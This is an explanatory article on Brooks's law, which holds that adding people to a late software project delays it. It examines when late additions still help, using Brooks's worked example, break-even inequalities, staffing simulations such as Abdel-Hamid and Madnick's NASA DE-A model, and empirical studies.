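# When adding people late still speeds up technical work

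## What Brooks's law says and what counts as an exception

Brooks's law is the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks (1931–2022), an American computer scientist who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and then of their operating system, published it in 1975 in a book of essays on managing programmers. Many managers nonetheless add people when a deadline slips. Lawyers and physicians told Brooks that the book describes their work too. Brooks meant the law as a rough rule and hedged it in the sentence that introduces it, and later researchers and critics have tried to work out when it fails. Knowing when it fails matters for any technical effort that is behind a fixed deadline, including an emergency in which people have only weeks or months to understand or fix a dangerous AI system.

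### Origin

System/360 was a family of computers, from a small office model to a supercomputer, that could all run the same programs. The plan called for a single operating system, OS/360. In ACM's *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview*, Brooks recalled that in December 1963 the software group proposed four mutually incompatible plans. He had already agreed to leave for the University of North Carolina, and he offered to spend his last nine months at IBM trying to rescue the software. The compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, went well, but the operating system didn't, and IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr., persuaded him to stay another year. Afterward, Watson remarked that nobody else at IBM had managed both a big hardware project and a big software project, and asked how they differed. Brooks had no ready answer, and he eventually wrote the book in reply.

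Brooks (1975) acknowledges in *The Mythical Man-Month* that OS/360 came out late, needed more memory than planned, cost IBM several times its estimate, and did not run well until several releases after the first. At the peak, more than 1,000 people worked on it, including writers, clerks, machine operators and managers, and the project took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. IBM added programmers after the system fell behind schedule, and it fell further behind.

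The title of *The Mythical Man-Month* refers to the unit managers used to estimate software projects, the work of one person for one month. Brooks objects that this unit treats people and months as interchangeable. Cost is proportional to people multiplied by months, since each person draws a salary every month, but progress is not. A manager who divides twelve person-months by six people and expects to finish in two months is wrongly assuming that progress scales the way cost does.

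Brooks states the law near the end of the chapter that shares the book's title: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He warns that he is "oversimplifying outrageously", and a few pages earlier he writes only that extra people may or may not help, depending on the kind of work. He based the law on his own experience and on conversations with managers of other very large projects. He called the book essentially a personal view and complained in it that the field had little data on productivity.

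### Time against number of workers

Brooks sketches four curves to explain why people and months are not interchangeable. Each curve plots the time a job takes against the number of people doing it.

Brooks's examples of perfectly divisible work are reaping wheat and picking cotton. The workers don't need to talk to each other, so twice as many finish in half the time. If a job contains W person-weeks of work and n people share it, it takes T = W/n weeks.

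Adding people does not shorten work that cannot be divided. Pregnancy, for example, takes nine months however many women are involved. Such work has a sequential constraint, meaning that one task must finish before another can start. Brooks thought many software tasks were like this because of debugging, where a programmer often has to find and fix one fault before the next one appears. Testing took up about half of the actual schedule in most of the projects he examined, and many of them were on time until the final tests of the whole system. A team may therefore discover that its project is late just when much of the remaining work has become hard to share.

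Most work can be divided but requires some communication among the people who share it. Each person must at least learn the technology, the goals and the plan. If that takes L weeks per person, the time becomes T = W/n + L. Adding people still shortens the job, but less than proportionally, and the job always takes more than L weeks.

Work with complex interrelations behaves differently, because its curve falls, reaches a lowest point and then climbs. Brooks drew this curve without an equation, but a simple one reproduces the shape. Suppose that every pair of workers must spend c person-weeks keeping their parts consistent. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and when the n workers share that burden equally it adds c(n−1)/2 weeks to the schedule:

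T = W/n + L + c(n−1)/2

The first term shrinks as the team grows and the last one increases, so the time is shortest when n is about √(2W/c). Suppose a job takes 72 person-weeks, communication between each pair of people takes one more person-week, and no one needs time to learn the job. Six people would finish in 14.5 weeks and twelve in 11.5, but twenty-four would need 14.5 weeks again because they would spend most of their time communicating. Brooks held that building software systems is this kind of work, and that communication soon outweighs the gains from dividing the task.

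The curves alone do not establish the law, however, because they compare teams that were at full size from the first day, whereas a late addition enlarges a team after work has begun and fallen behind. A job that would have finished sooner with a larger team from the start can be too far along for new people to speed it up. In the example above, twelve people finish sooner than six. But if the six have already worked for ten weeks, they have 4.5 weeks left, and six recruits who need five weeks to learn the system will contribute nothing before the original team would have finished.

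Brooks accepted that very large systems need many people, and his warning concerns when they join. He calculated how long a team of ten would have taken to build OS/360, generously assuming that they were seven times as productive as mediocre programmers and that having fewer colleagues to talk to made them another seven times as productive. They would still have needed ten years, by which time the product might have been obsolete.

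### What a late addition costs

In the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1995) names three ways adding people increases the total effort: training the new people, repartitioning the work, and additional communication.

Training takes time from both newcomers and existing staff. Each newcomer goes through a ramp-up, the period between arrival and full productivity. Nobody can do another person's learning, so the total time spent on it grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. The existing staff are the only people who know the system, so they have to stop building it to explain it. One veteran can teach several recruits together, so the time lost to teaching may grow more slowly than the number of learners. In an interview for Fortune's *Quoted Often, Followed Rarely* (2005), Brooks added that new people also go through a period when they introduce errors into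 the work. A newcomer's net contribution can be negative during that period, because somebody else has to find and repair the errors.

According to the notes to Brooks's book, V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30 percent a year before its informal structure and lines of communication are strained. F. J. Corbató of MIT pointed out that a long project should expect turnover of 20 percent a year, so even a team of constant size is always training someone. These are two managers' rules of thumb, but they suggest that the trouble comes from taking in many people at once with little time left, rather than from newcomers as such.

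Repartitioning means dividing the work again among more people. Sometimes a manager can split an existing piece in two and leave the rest alone. But often the boundaries between pieces have to move, and then, as Brooks notes, the team loses some work it had already finished and needs longer to test the system as a whole. The people who understand the system best also have to spend time deciding who will do what, when the newcomers need them as teachers.

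The last demand on a team's time is coordination, which means keeping its members' work consistent. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, each of n people has n−1 partners. Multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n−1)/2 pairs.

| People | Partners for each person | Pairs in the team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 8 | 36 |

Tripling a team from three to nine multiplies the number of pairs of people by twelve. This growth is quadratic, so doubling a large team roughly quadruples the pairs. Writers on software often call it exponential, as Fowler (2026) does in *Mythical Man Month*, but exponential growth would make teams of even a few dozen people unworkable.

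The formula also assumes that every worker must coordinate with every other. A thousand people make 499,500 pairs, and nobody at IBM supposed that each member of the OS/360 staff would consult all the others. Brooks describes the purpose of organisation as reducing how much communication a project needs, and a team whose members each deal with a few colleagues has far fewer links than the formula gives. But problems that three or four people must settle jointly take more effort than a count of pairs suggests. How closely a project matches the formula depends on how its work fits together.

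A team loses time to training and repartitioning the work only once, around when people are added, and may recover that time if enough work remains, but it loses time to coordination every week until the end. If the added coordination takes more time than the new people contribute, the larger team will never catch up, however early they join.

### What counts as an exception

A late addition is an exception to Brooks's law if the work finishes sooner than it would have if the original team had carried on alone from the day of the decision. Brooks uses this standard when he predicts that a team enlarged by repeated additions will deliver later than the original three people would have on a revised schedule. He also predicts a poorer product, so the comparison must assume the same product at the same quality. If a team adds people and also drops half the features, finishing sooner does not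 show that the added people helped.

Managers and critics often judge additions by other standards. Suppose three people have promised a system for the end of June, but at the end of April they realise they won't finish until the end of October. Three more people join, and the team finishes at the end of August. The addition is an exception because it brought the work in two months sooner. The project was still two months late, though, and it cost more, since the work after April took 24 person-months instead of 18. Output per person also fell by a quarter. Someone who wanted the June date, a lower bill or undiminished productivity could fairly call the addition a failure, but none of those complaints bears on whether the law held.

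The same test applies to claims that the law is obsolete. Casado and Nagaraj (2026), in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, argue that AI companies have escaped it by buying computing power instead of building large teams. This approach avoids adding people, so it isn't a case of late additions speeding up the work.

Exceptions are hard to identify because nobody observes how the same project would have gone without the added people. IBM added people to OS/360 and finished it late, but a project that finishes late after adding people might have finished even later without them. Evidence for or against an exception therefore has to come from models of how projects run, experiments, or comparisons between sufficiently similar projects.

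An addition can pass the test and still be the wrong decision, because carrying on unchanged is rarely the only alternative. Brooks told Fortune that a manager with a late project can officially move the date, far enough that it will not have to move again. The manager can also cut some of the work, or deliver the essentials first and leave the rest for a second version. In an emergency, moving the date may be impossible, which makes the other two options and late additions more important.

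### Brooks's verdict after twenty years

By 1995 other researchers had built models of late projects in which adding people always raised the cost but did not always delay the finish. Brooks accepted these qualifications and thought they made the law more useful, though he objected that the models left out the effort of repartitioning the work, which he had often found far from trivial. He still defended the unqualified law as the best "zeroth-order approximation to the truth", meaning a single answer that ignores how circumstances vary. On this view, a manager who knows nothing particular about a late project should expect new people to delay it. Brooks wanted the rule to stop managers from adding staff by reflex. He also warned that his newer opinions rested on less experience than the original book, since he had spent the intervening years at a university, working on small projects.

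Brooks's law is a default, so it doesn't cover what a manager should expect when they know something specific about the project. When Fortune asked Brooks whether it applied in fields such as law and medicine, he replied that this depended heavily on how much information people had to communicate. Most of the exceptions that he and his critics have proposed involve four conditions, which either reduce that communication or leave enough time for it. The first is enough time for the newcomers' output to make up for the work lost when they joined. The second is independent tasks, which people can do at the same time without consulting one another. The third is modular work, divided into parts that meet at fixed interfaces, so that a newcomer can take over one part without knowing the inside of the rest. The fourth is pre-trained newcomers, who already have most of the knowledge the work needs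 and so take little of anyone's time to teach.

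## When a newcomer repays the cost of joining

A newcomer takes working time from a team before adding any output. The break-even point comes when the added output makes up for the work lost by adding the newcomer. A late addition speeds up the work only if the team reaches that point before the original team would have finished alone. Brooks uses a small numerical example in *The Mythical Man-Month* to argue that it comes too late. He gives figures for only some of the losses, but his example determines how large the others must be for Brooks's law to hold.

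### An addition that only breaks even

In the example, a manager estimates a task at 12 person-months and assigns three people to it for four months. The plan sets a milestone at the end of each month, but the team needs two months to reach the first one. Suppose the manager misjudged only that first part. Nine person-months remain, so the three people would finish at the end of month 5, one month late, after 15 person-months of work. Finishing on time would take 4.5 people for the remaining two months, so the manager adds two people.

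One of the three veterans spends month 3 training the two recruits. The other two veterans complete 2 person-months of work, which leaves 7. All five people then share the work and finish 1.4 months later, at month 4.4, after 18 person-months in all. Adding the recruits uses 3 extra person-months and brings the finish forward by about eighteen days.

Brooks instead holds that the enlarged team delivers at month 5, when the original three would have, because it also has to repartition the work from three parts into five. He doesn't give the amount of extra work, but it can be calculated from his date. Five people supply 10 person-months between the end of month 3 and the end of month 5, and only 7 remained, so repartitioning and extra testing must take up the other 3. That figure and the finish at month 4.4 aren't in the book. They are recalculated from its assumptions, as is the table below,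 which counts only training as extra work.

| Months since the start | Person-months left, original three | Person-months left, enlarged team |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The enlarged team catches up at month 3.5, when it has done as much work as the original three would have. A manager who checks progress at the end of month 3 will find the team still behind that mark, and Brooks warns that managers are then tempted to add even more people. In this example, if two more recruits arrive at the end of month 3 and one of the five trains them for a month, 3 person-months of work remain when the training ends. The seven people then finish at month 4.43, about a day later than the five would have.

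Adding four people at the end of month 2 works better in theory. Brooks calculates that, if training were the only extra work, seven people would complete the last 7 person-months exactly on time. He adds that the manager would need even more recruits to cover repartitioning and testing, and that a team of seven needs a different kind of organisation from a team of three.

### An addition that should pay off easily

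Now suppose every part of the task will take twice as long as the manager planned. Eighteen person-months remain after month 2, and three people would finish at the end of month 8. Meeting the original date would take nine people, so the manager adds six. Brooks leaves the effects of this addition as an exercise for the reader, but he writes that "without a doubt" the original three would deliver sooner.

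The exercise doesn't support his claim. Even if training six recruits stops all other work for month 3, nine people then share the remaining 18 person-months and finish at the end of month 5, three months before the original team would have. If they also threw away the first three people's work and started again after the training, they would still complete all 24 person-months by month 5.7. To delay them until month 8, repartitioning alone would have to add 27 person-months, which is more than the whole project.

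Coordination could also cause the delay, since nine people form 36 pairs and three people form only three. Suppose each pair spends one sixth of a person-month every month keeping its work consistent. The original team of three then loses half a person-month each month and completes 2.5, so it does 15 person-months of productive work in the six months it still needs. The team of nine loses 6 person-months each month and completes 3, so it needs five months after the training to do the same work. It finishes at the end of month 8, at the same time as the original team would.

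The enlarged team would therefore finish later only if coordination took more than two thirds of its time. In a forty-hour week, each person would spend over three hours with each of eight colleagues and have about thirteen hours left for anything else. If there were other costs too, each could be smaller. For example, if coordination took a third of the nine people's time, another 13.5 person-months of repartitioning would make the two teams finish at the same time, but that is still more than twice the work the original three had done when the recruits arrived.

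These figures assume that nine people can all work usefully at the same time, which Brooks denied for much software work, particularly debugging. His prediction also concerns a manager who keeps adding people. If a manager did so every month and stopped the whole team each time to train them, the project would never finish. But his law isn't limited to repeated additions, and adding six people once, at the end of month 2, gets the project done sooner than the original team would unless adding them takes up an enormous amount of time.

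### The condition for breaking even

Derek Jones derived a general condition in Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law*, a 2014 blog post on software engineering. Let *a* be the original team's output per month, and *D* the number of months between the newcomers' arrival and delivery. Without newcomers, the team completes *aD* in that time. With them, training takes up the first *t* months, and the team's output over those months falls by the training cost, *K*. Afterwards the newcomers add *e* per month. The addition pays off if

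(*at* − *K*) + (*a* + *e*)(*D* − *t*) > *aD*

The original team's output cancels from both sides, which leaves

*D* − *t* > *K*/*e*

The time left after training must therefore exceed the work lost to training divided by the newcomers' rate of output. The size of the original team matters only because it affects the other quantities. *D* has to run to the date when the original team would actually have finished, not the date it promised.

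In the first version of the example, *K* is 1 person-month and *e* is 2 person-months per month, so the newcomers need half a month after training to repay their cost. They have two, from the end of month 3 to the end of month 5. Jones has no term for repartitioning, but it is a one-off cost like training, so it belongs in the numerator. Calling it *R*, the condition becomes

*D* − *t* > (*K* + *R*)/*e*

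Meeting Brooks's date requires 3 person-months of work, so the right-hand side is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 months. This equals the time available, so the inequality reproduces his tie.

Coordination recurs every month, so it reduces *e* instead. In the version with nine people and heavy coordination, monthly output rises only from 2.5 person-months to 3, so the six newcomers together add half a person-month each month. The month of training took 2.5 person-months of productive work from the team. Making that up at 0.5 person-months a month takes five months, which is again all the time available.

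### The dispute over training and repartitioning

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks’ Law Repealed?*, called the month of training in Brooks's example "absurdly conservative". He asked how three people could have done enough in two months for anyone to need a month to learn it. He agreed that training takes time from productive people, but far less than the law requires. A post in Communications of the ACM (2019) described McConnell's article as a "definitive refutation" of the law.

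A shorter training period would help. If one veteran could train the two recruits in a quarter of a month, five people would finish at month 3.95, just inside the original schedule. But even a full month of training leaves the enlarged team more than two weeks ahead of the original one, so Brooks's tie depends on the effort of repartitioning the work. McConnell's article doesn't discuss that effort, though Brooks had complained four years earlier that two models of late projects ignored it. If McConnell is right about training and Brooks is right that repartitioning takes 3 person-months, the five people finish at month 4.55, which is still a small exception to the law.

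McConnell relies on what seems reasonable rather than on measurements of training, and training may take longer than he allows. A reader of Jones's post suggested that newcomers could start quickly on a system built from separate, documented modules. Jones replied that newcomers spend less time learning the existing code than learning the assumptions and goals behind it, which are scattered among the team and often not written down. Three people can make many decisions about these in two months. Jones also thought that training must have taken unusual effort on the project Brooks managed, because almost everything about it was new at the time. He had looked for data on how much effort training takes on software projects and found none he could use.

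The time lost to adding people also depends on how a team brings them in. Shukla (2002), in *Pair Programming and the Factors Affecting Brooks' Law*, used surveys and a mathematical model to study teams whose programmers work two to a computer and regularly change partners. Shukla concluded that this practice shortens the time veterans spend mentoring and the time newcomers take to learn the project. Lutz Prechelt, commenting on Jones's post, recommended sending all the newcomers' questions to one veteran with a broad knowledge of the project, so that everyone else can keep working. He also advised giving newcomers tasks they can almost manage already, so that they teach themselves.

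More recent figures suggest that newcomers can start contributing much sooner than they usually do. *EngThrive* (2026), a paper on measuring and improving software developers' work, describes an organisation of about 4,000 developers that gave new hires a trivial first task. Those hires submitted their first change to the shared code 30 percent sooner, and over their first twelve months they submitted 23 percent more changes than a control group. Interviews suggested that the first change matters because it forces newcomers to set up the software and learn the team's tools and vocabulary. Elsewhere, an AI onboarding tool cut the time to a first change by 65 percent. It automated the set-up, the search for documentation and the introduction to the code, which had delayed new hires for days or weeks. These results are better evidence of how soon newcomers begin than of how much of the veterans'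 time they use, and a first change comes well before full productivity. Still, they suggest that a fixed month of training is a poor assumption for a well-equipped team.

This dispute has no comparable figures for repartitioning, but a scheduling rule Brooks used offers a rough check on the 3 person-months. He allots a third of a project to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing the parts and a quarter to testing the whole system. On a task of 12 person-months, that makes 4 for planning and 3 for the final system test. At the first milestone the team has completed 3 person-months of the scheduled work, so by this rule it is still planning and has written no code. To lose 3 person-months, it would have to discard all the work it had done by the milestone or double the system test.

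That figure seems too high for an addition made so early. It is more plausible later in a project, because the team has more finished work to lose and the parts of that work depend more on each other. Repartitioning therefore tends to set the team back most when the newcomers have the least time left to make up the lost time.

### What the inequality leaves out

Jones assumes that newcomers reach full output on the day their training ends, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. In practice their output rises gradually, perhaps starting during training. He does not know how long the rise takes, and notes that developers' performance may differ by a factor of five anyway.

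The result can change a good deal if newcomers become productive gradually. Suppose the two recruits in Brooks's first case finish training at the end of month 3, start with no output, and improve steadily until they match the veterans at the end of month 5. Over those two months they contribute 2 person-months instead of 4. If nothing but training also slows the team, it finishes at about month 4.8 rather than 4.4. It would then take only 1 person-month of repartitioning, instead of 3, to make the team finish no sooner than it would have without the recruits. Brooks's pessimism about this case is therefore much easier to defend if newcomers improve slowly than if they are fully productive right after training.

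Newcomers also make mistakes. McConnell, despite his doubts about the law, recalls new hires whose errors set a whole project back. Fixing mistakes reduces the newcomers' net output, *e*. If every two days of a newcomer's work create one day of repairs for somebody else, *e* falls by half and the time needed to break even doubles. In Brooks's first case, the team then breaks even one month after training instead of half a month, which is still soon enough. With his 3 person-months of repartitioning included, breaking even takes four months instead of two, and the addition delays the project.

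Counting the hours veterans spend teaching may also understate the time a team loses to training. When a veteran stops to help a newcomer, colleagues waiting for that veteran's work may have to stop too. Jones noted that a team could record every conversation between newcomers and existing staff and still miss these delays. He could imagine a project coming to a halt if many people joined at once, because small delays would spread from each task to the ones that depend on it.

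The inequality doesn't account for this congestion. If one veteran can train any number of people in a month, *K* stays at 1 while *e* grows with every recruit, and twenty newcomers would make up for the lost work in a twentieth of a month. If each newcomer needs separate teaching, *K* and *e* grow in proportion, and the break-even time doesn't depend on how many arrive. Neither assumption is realistic for a large intake.

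Meneely, Rotella and Williams (2011), in *Does Adding Manpower Also Affect Quality?*, provide some evidence on both errors and large intakes. They followed one Cisco networking product for five years, during which between 244 and 390 people changed its code in any eight-month period. For each month, they compared customer-reported failures per hour of use with how the team had changed between four and twelve months earlier. Quality was better after periods with many new developers, but worse after periods in which the monthly number of new developers was rising.

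The study covers one product and measures its quality, not how fast the team worked. Overall, the team grew and the product improved over the five years, so the link between newcomers and better quality may only reflect two trends that happened to coincide. This objection applies less to the result for accelerating growth, because acceleration was not correlated with the team's size. On its own, acceleration accounted for 19 percent of the variation in the failure rate.

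Meneely and colleagues suggest that a team that adds the same number of people every month learns to set aside time for training them, whereas a team whose intake keeps rising has to find more time each month. They advise a manager who wants twelve more developers within three months to add four each month, rather than two, then four, then six. A late project that has not recruited for some time has no such routine, so even a steady intake would begin with a sudden increase in the time its veterans spend teaching.

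## How early people must be added

A break-even calculation treats adding people as a single event that takes a fixed amount of effort. On a real project, recruits take weeks to arrive, newcomers gradually become experienced enough to teach others, and managers use progress reports that may be wrong to decide how many people to hire. Since the 1980s, researchers have used computer simulations to follow these changes day by day. They can also simulate the same project twice and change only when people join, which is impossible with a real project.

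### How a staffing simulation works

Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick developed an influential simulation of this kind from interviews with software managers in five organisations. *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) outlines its parts. The program keeps running totals, called stocks, of the remaining work, the newly hired staff and the experienced staff, and updates them as simulated time passes.

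The simulated manager starts by dividing the work that seems to remain by the time left. If 600 person-days seem to remain and the deadline is 50 days away, the project needs twelve people. A manager who has eight will want to hire, but also cares about keeping the team stable and will not take on more newcomers than the veterans can handle. The manual for Vensim, a simulation program, gives a simple version of this rule:

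people wanted = *w* × people needed + (1 − *w*) × people now

Here *w*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the manager's willingness to change the team's size. If *w* is 0.5, the manager with eight people aims for ten instead of twelve. Willingness falls as the project goes on, and according to the manual, staffing changes are rarely appropriate once a project is 80 percent complete.

Recruits join the stock of new staff after a hiring delay. According to *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, which adapts the model, Abdel-Hamid and Madnick gave each newcomer half the potential output of a veteran. Newcomers move to the experienced stock after an assimilation delay, the model's version of ramp-up, and until then they take up some of the veterans' time. The model also subtracts time lost to communication, which grows with the team. The remaining working time goes into designing, coding and testing,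 and some of that work produces errors that someone must fix later.

The program tracks reported progress separately from real progress. Early on, managers tend to measure progress by how much of the budget they have spent, so the progress they report matches the plan. The simulated manager starts hiring heavily only when the shortfall becomes visible near the end. The model therefore generates the timing of late additions, whereas the break-even inequality takes the date of an addition as given.

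In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) found that how quickly people leave, join and learn the work can raise a simulated project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent.

### Late hiring on a NASA project

Abdel-Hamid tested the model on DE-A, a NASA project to write software that would process a satellite's data and control its orientation. NASA planned for 16,000 lines of code, 1,100 person-days of work and 320 working days. The finished system had 24,400 lines and took 2,200 person-days and 380 working days. The managers gradually discovered the work missing from the plan, but for most of the design and coding they added people rather than extend the schedule. The software had to be complete 90 days before the satellite's launch. As that deadline approached, the managers stopped worrying about keeping the team stable and were still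 hiring at a stage when most projects are shrinking. The simulation closely reproduced this pattern.

In *The dynamics of software project staffing*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) used the model to test how far people and months were interchangeable on a real project. He and Madnick developed the analysis in their 1991 book, *Software Project Dynamics*. They concluded, as Brooks accepted in 1995, that late additions always raise the cost but do not always delay the finish. They found that adding people early is much safer than adding them late, because the team needs weeks to recover from the initial loss of output.

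Adding people raises a project's cost if the larger team gets less done per person-day than the original team would have, which is almost certain while the veterans are teaching the newcomers. It delays the finish only if the newcomers don't make up for the work lost by adding them before the project would otherwise have finished.

Abdel-Hamid's 1990 paper shows how much timing can matter. He simulated DE-A twice more with the same target of 237 working days, but gave the simulated manager different estimates of the effort required. With an estimate of 3,500 person-days, the manager assembled a large team early and kept it fairly stable, while with an estimate of 1,305, the manager started with a small team and hired heavily toward the end.

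| Simulated staffing | Working days | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Large team early | 243 | 3,516 |
| Small team, late hiring | 316 | 2,588 |

Hiring early rather than late brought the finish forward by 73 days and raised the cost by 36 percent. Both runs added people, so the comparison doesn't show whether hiring late finished the work sooner than hiring no one.

A further set of runs shows roughly how much extra effort the late hiring on DE-A required. Abdel-Hamid kept the schedule at 380 days, let the simulated manager know the system's true size from the start, and tried a range of effort estimates. The best of these would have saved NASA 234 person-days, about a tenth of what it actually used. He attributes the waste to the original underestimate, which left the project understaffed at first and led to an expensive expansion at the end.

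### Which assumptions produce a delay

Stutzke built a simpler model in 1994 and reached a similar conclusion. Brooks describes it as a detailed account of how a team absorbs new workers, including the time their mentors lose. Stutzke checked the model against a real project that had fallen behind schedule midway. Its managers doubled the staff, and the project met its original date.

That is a stronger result than an exception to Brooks's law requires. A team that had already slipped probably could not have recovered the whole delay at its old size unless the schedule had a lot of slack. But this is one project, and its managers acted in the middle rather than near the end. Stutzke also gave a lot of advice on training newcomers and equipping them with tools, and warned that people who join late should follow the team's existing process, not try to improve it.

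Stutzke left out the extra communication in a larger team because he considered it a minor effect. Robert Smallshire's simulation in *Predictive Models of Development Teams and the Systems They Build* shows how much that choice can matter. It adds one assumption at a time to a project of 500 function points, a measure of software size. Twenty people who each complete a tenth of a function point a day finish in 250 days. If they start at 80 percent of that rate and rise to 120 percent after an average of 20 days, they finish in 215. Adding training, which takes a quarter of a veteran's time for each newcomer, raises the total to 220 days, and adding communication raises it to 286.

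Smallshire then adds people on day 110. Adding five moves the finish from day 286 to day 283, but adding ten delays it to day 307. The total time worked by everyone up to the finish rises by about 800 person-days with five recruits and about 2,400 with ten.

Ten recruits do worse than five because the time lost to communication grows so quickly with team size. The increase from 220 to 286 days implies that a team of twenty loses about 23 percent of its time to communication. Smallshire uses a quadratic formula from Abdel-Hamid for this loss. If each person's lost share rises with the square of the team's size, it reaches about 36 percent in a team of twenty-five and 52 percent in a team of thirty. Thirty people then get less done each day than twenty, so ten recruits would delay the project however early they joined.

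Brooks's count of pairs implies that communication losses grow more slowly. If each person loses a fixed amount of time to each colleague, the lost share rises from 23 percent in a team of twenty to about 35 percent in a team of thirty. Adding the same ten recruits on day 110 would then finish the project about a month earlier. Whether this project follows Brooks's law therefore depends on how communication grows with team size, the only difference between the two versions.

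Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999), in *Brooks' Law Revisited*, found that the order of tasks matters too. They simulated projects with many different arrangements of tasks. Adding people always raised the cost, but it delayed the finish only when sequential constraints reached a certain level. Each project also had a latest time, *T*, by which enough people had to join. *T* differs between projects, so no single fraction of the schedule can serve as a general cut-off.

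A model can also give a result that its visible assumptions don't explain. Caulfield, Kohli and Maj (2004), in *Sociology in Software Engineering*, simulated eight developers on a project planned for 12 months but heading for just over 24. Each developer coordinated with only some of the others, and newcomers took six months to become fully productive. In month 8 the manager decided to hire four more people, who started around month 10. The project finished only slightly sooner, and doubling the team instead saved just one more month.

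That gain is surprisingly small. With 14 months to go, four extra people should save about four months, even after allowing for their slow start. Caulfield and colleagues suspected that something was limiting the gain but did not identify it. Until someone does, their finding that late additions help only slightly is weak evidence about real teams.

Simulations can show which assumptions lead to a delay, but not how often real projects satisfy them. Researchers have checked Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model more thoroughly than most, with five case studies in organisations that had not taken part in the original interviews. But a model that reproduces what happened on a project may still be wrong about what would have happened with different staffing, which is what Brooks's law is about. Stutzke's project is useful because it doesn't depend on a model in this way, but one success cannot show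 how common such successes are.

### McConnell's argument from bad estimates

If adding people early is safer, a manager needs to know how far along the project is. McConnell argues that managers of late projects usually misjudge this and have far more time left than they think.

His first premise is that estimates are bad. He cites a survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, in which the average business software project overran its schedule by 120 percent. More than half of the late projects had also dropped significant features and would have been even later with them. His second premise is that tracking is bad. He writes that most project teams think they are 90 percent complete for the last half of the project.

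Together, these premises imply that a team expecting to finish in three weeks may need six months. It turns down help because nobody could learn the work in three weeks. When the schedule slips again, it turns down help for the same reason. Six months later, everyone wishes they had hired at the first slip, when newcomers would have had plenty of time to become productive. Together with McConnell's view that training takes less time than Brooks assumed, this means managers can safely add people much later in a project than they believe.

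DE-A's estimated progress rose roughly as planned to between 80 and 90 percent complete and then crawled, which supports the premise about tracking. Neimeier (1994), in *Dynamics Software Life cycle Model*, cites Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's observation that managers generally don't know a project's real progress until it is 80 percent complete. The Vensim manual advises against changing the team after that same point, so a manager who follows its advice may stop hiring just when the need for more people becomes clear.

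McConnell illustrates his argument with an imaginary 12-month project. In month 9, the manager proposes adding two people, but the developers refuse because they think they are 75 percent done. In month 11, they admit that they will miss the release date. The manager adds two people and moves the release to month 14. When month 14 passes without a release, the developers blame Brooks's law. The team releases the software in month 16, with significantly fewer features than planned.

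McConnell doesn't give the size of the team or the amount of work lost by adding people, but we can use the figures from Brooks's example. Suppose that three people start the project, that one of them spends a month training the two recruits, and that repartitioning takes 3 person-months. The recruits then need three months after joining to make up for the lost work. If they had joined at the end of month 9, they would have made up for it by the end of month 12, when the developers expected to finish, so refusing help was reasonable on the developers' estimate.

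But the estimate was wrong. From the end of month 11 to the end of month 16, the enlarged team supplied 22 person-months of work and spent 3 of them on repartitioning. The original three people would have needed until about month 17.3 to do the remaining 19 person-months of work. The recruits therefore brought the release forward by more than a month, even though the project missed its revised date after they arrived. If they had joined at the end of month 9 instead, the team would have finished at about month 15.2.

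The same dates also fit Brooks's law. If repartitioning had taken more than 7 person-months, about a fifth of the work the team had done by month 11, the original three alone would have finished before month 16. The missed target therefore cannot show whether adding people delayed the project, and McConnell asks what the project is supposed to be later than.

McConnell's advice to "go ahead and add staff" to chaotic projects is harder to accept. These projects do have more time left than managers realise, but training newcomers and redividing the work also take more effort. McConnell himself observes that well-controlled projects have better documents and designs, which make the work easier to divide and teach. The extra time in a chaotic project may not be enough to make up for the extra effort. The work that managers don't realise is left may also be largely debugging that few people can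 share. An average overrun of 120 percent also doesn't show how much time a typical late project has left, since a few disasters can raise an average considerably.

McConnell also criticizes a narrower version of Brooks's law, which he takes to apply only to a project's final phases. In Brooks's example, the new people join halfway through the planned schedule. Both think that adding people eventually becomes counterproductive, but they disagree about how soon.

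### Managers who know about the delays

Better estimates would help only if managers used them well. In *An Experimental Investigation of Time Delays in Software Project Staffing*, Bosley (1994) tested how people make hiring decisions when they know how long recruits will take to arrive and learn. About fifty graduate students in information technology management each ran the same simulated project, based on data from NASA. Every 40 working days, they read a progress report and set the team's size. Their goal was to finish on schedule at the lowest cost.

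Bosley, whose adviser was Abdel-Hamid, divided the students into four groups and told each group its own delays. Recruits took an average of either 12 or 60 working days to arrive, and then either 9 or 80 to learn the work. In the group with both long delays, each newcomer worked at half speed while learning and took up a quarter of a veteran's time. A hiring decision therefore took about 140 days to have its full effect in that group, compared with 21 days in the group with both short delays.

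Despite this difference, the students' average team sizes did not differ significantly between the groups, though how far they strayed from the best size did. The group with both long delays did worst in percentage terms throughout the project, and the students' errors did not shrink significantly as the project went on. The group whose recruits arrived quickly but learned slowly added people again near the end, when newcomers would have had little time to become useful.

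The participants were students, though Bosley argued that their training and management experience made them reasonable substitutes for software managers. He compared their staffing decisions with an optimum but did not analyse when their projects finished, so the experiment shows that they hired poorly but not that this made their projects late. It still gives Brooks's rule of thumb some support. If managers who know about the delays involved in adding people fail to allow for them, a general warning against late hiring may prevent more bad additions than good ones.

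### When the deadline cannot move

The managers McConnell describes have more time than they think only because their projects run past the planned date. If the software has to work by the end of month 12, a poor estimate only means that more work remains than the team realises, with no extra months to do it in.

With a fixed deadline, adding people is useful if the team gets more done by that date than it would have without them. The new people must therefore make up for the work lost by adding them before the deadline, regardless of when the original team would have finished. In McConnell's example, under the same assumptions as before, this takes three months, so they must join before the end of month 9. If they join at the end of month 11, they finish training at the deadline, and the team has lost a person-month of work, not counting any lost to repartitioning.

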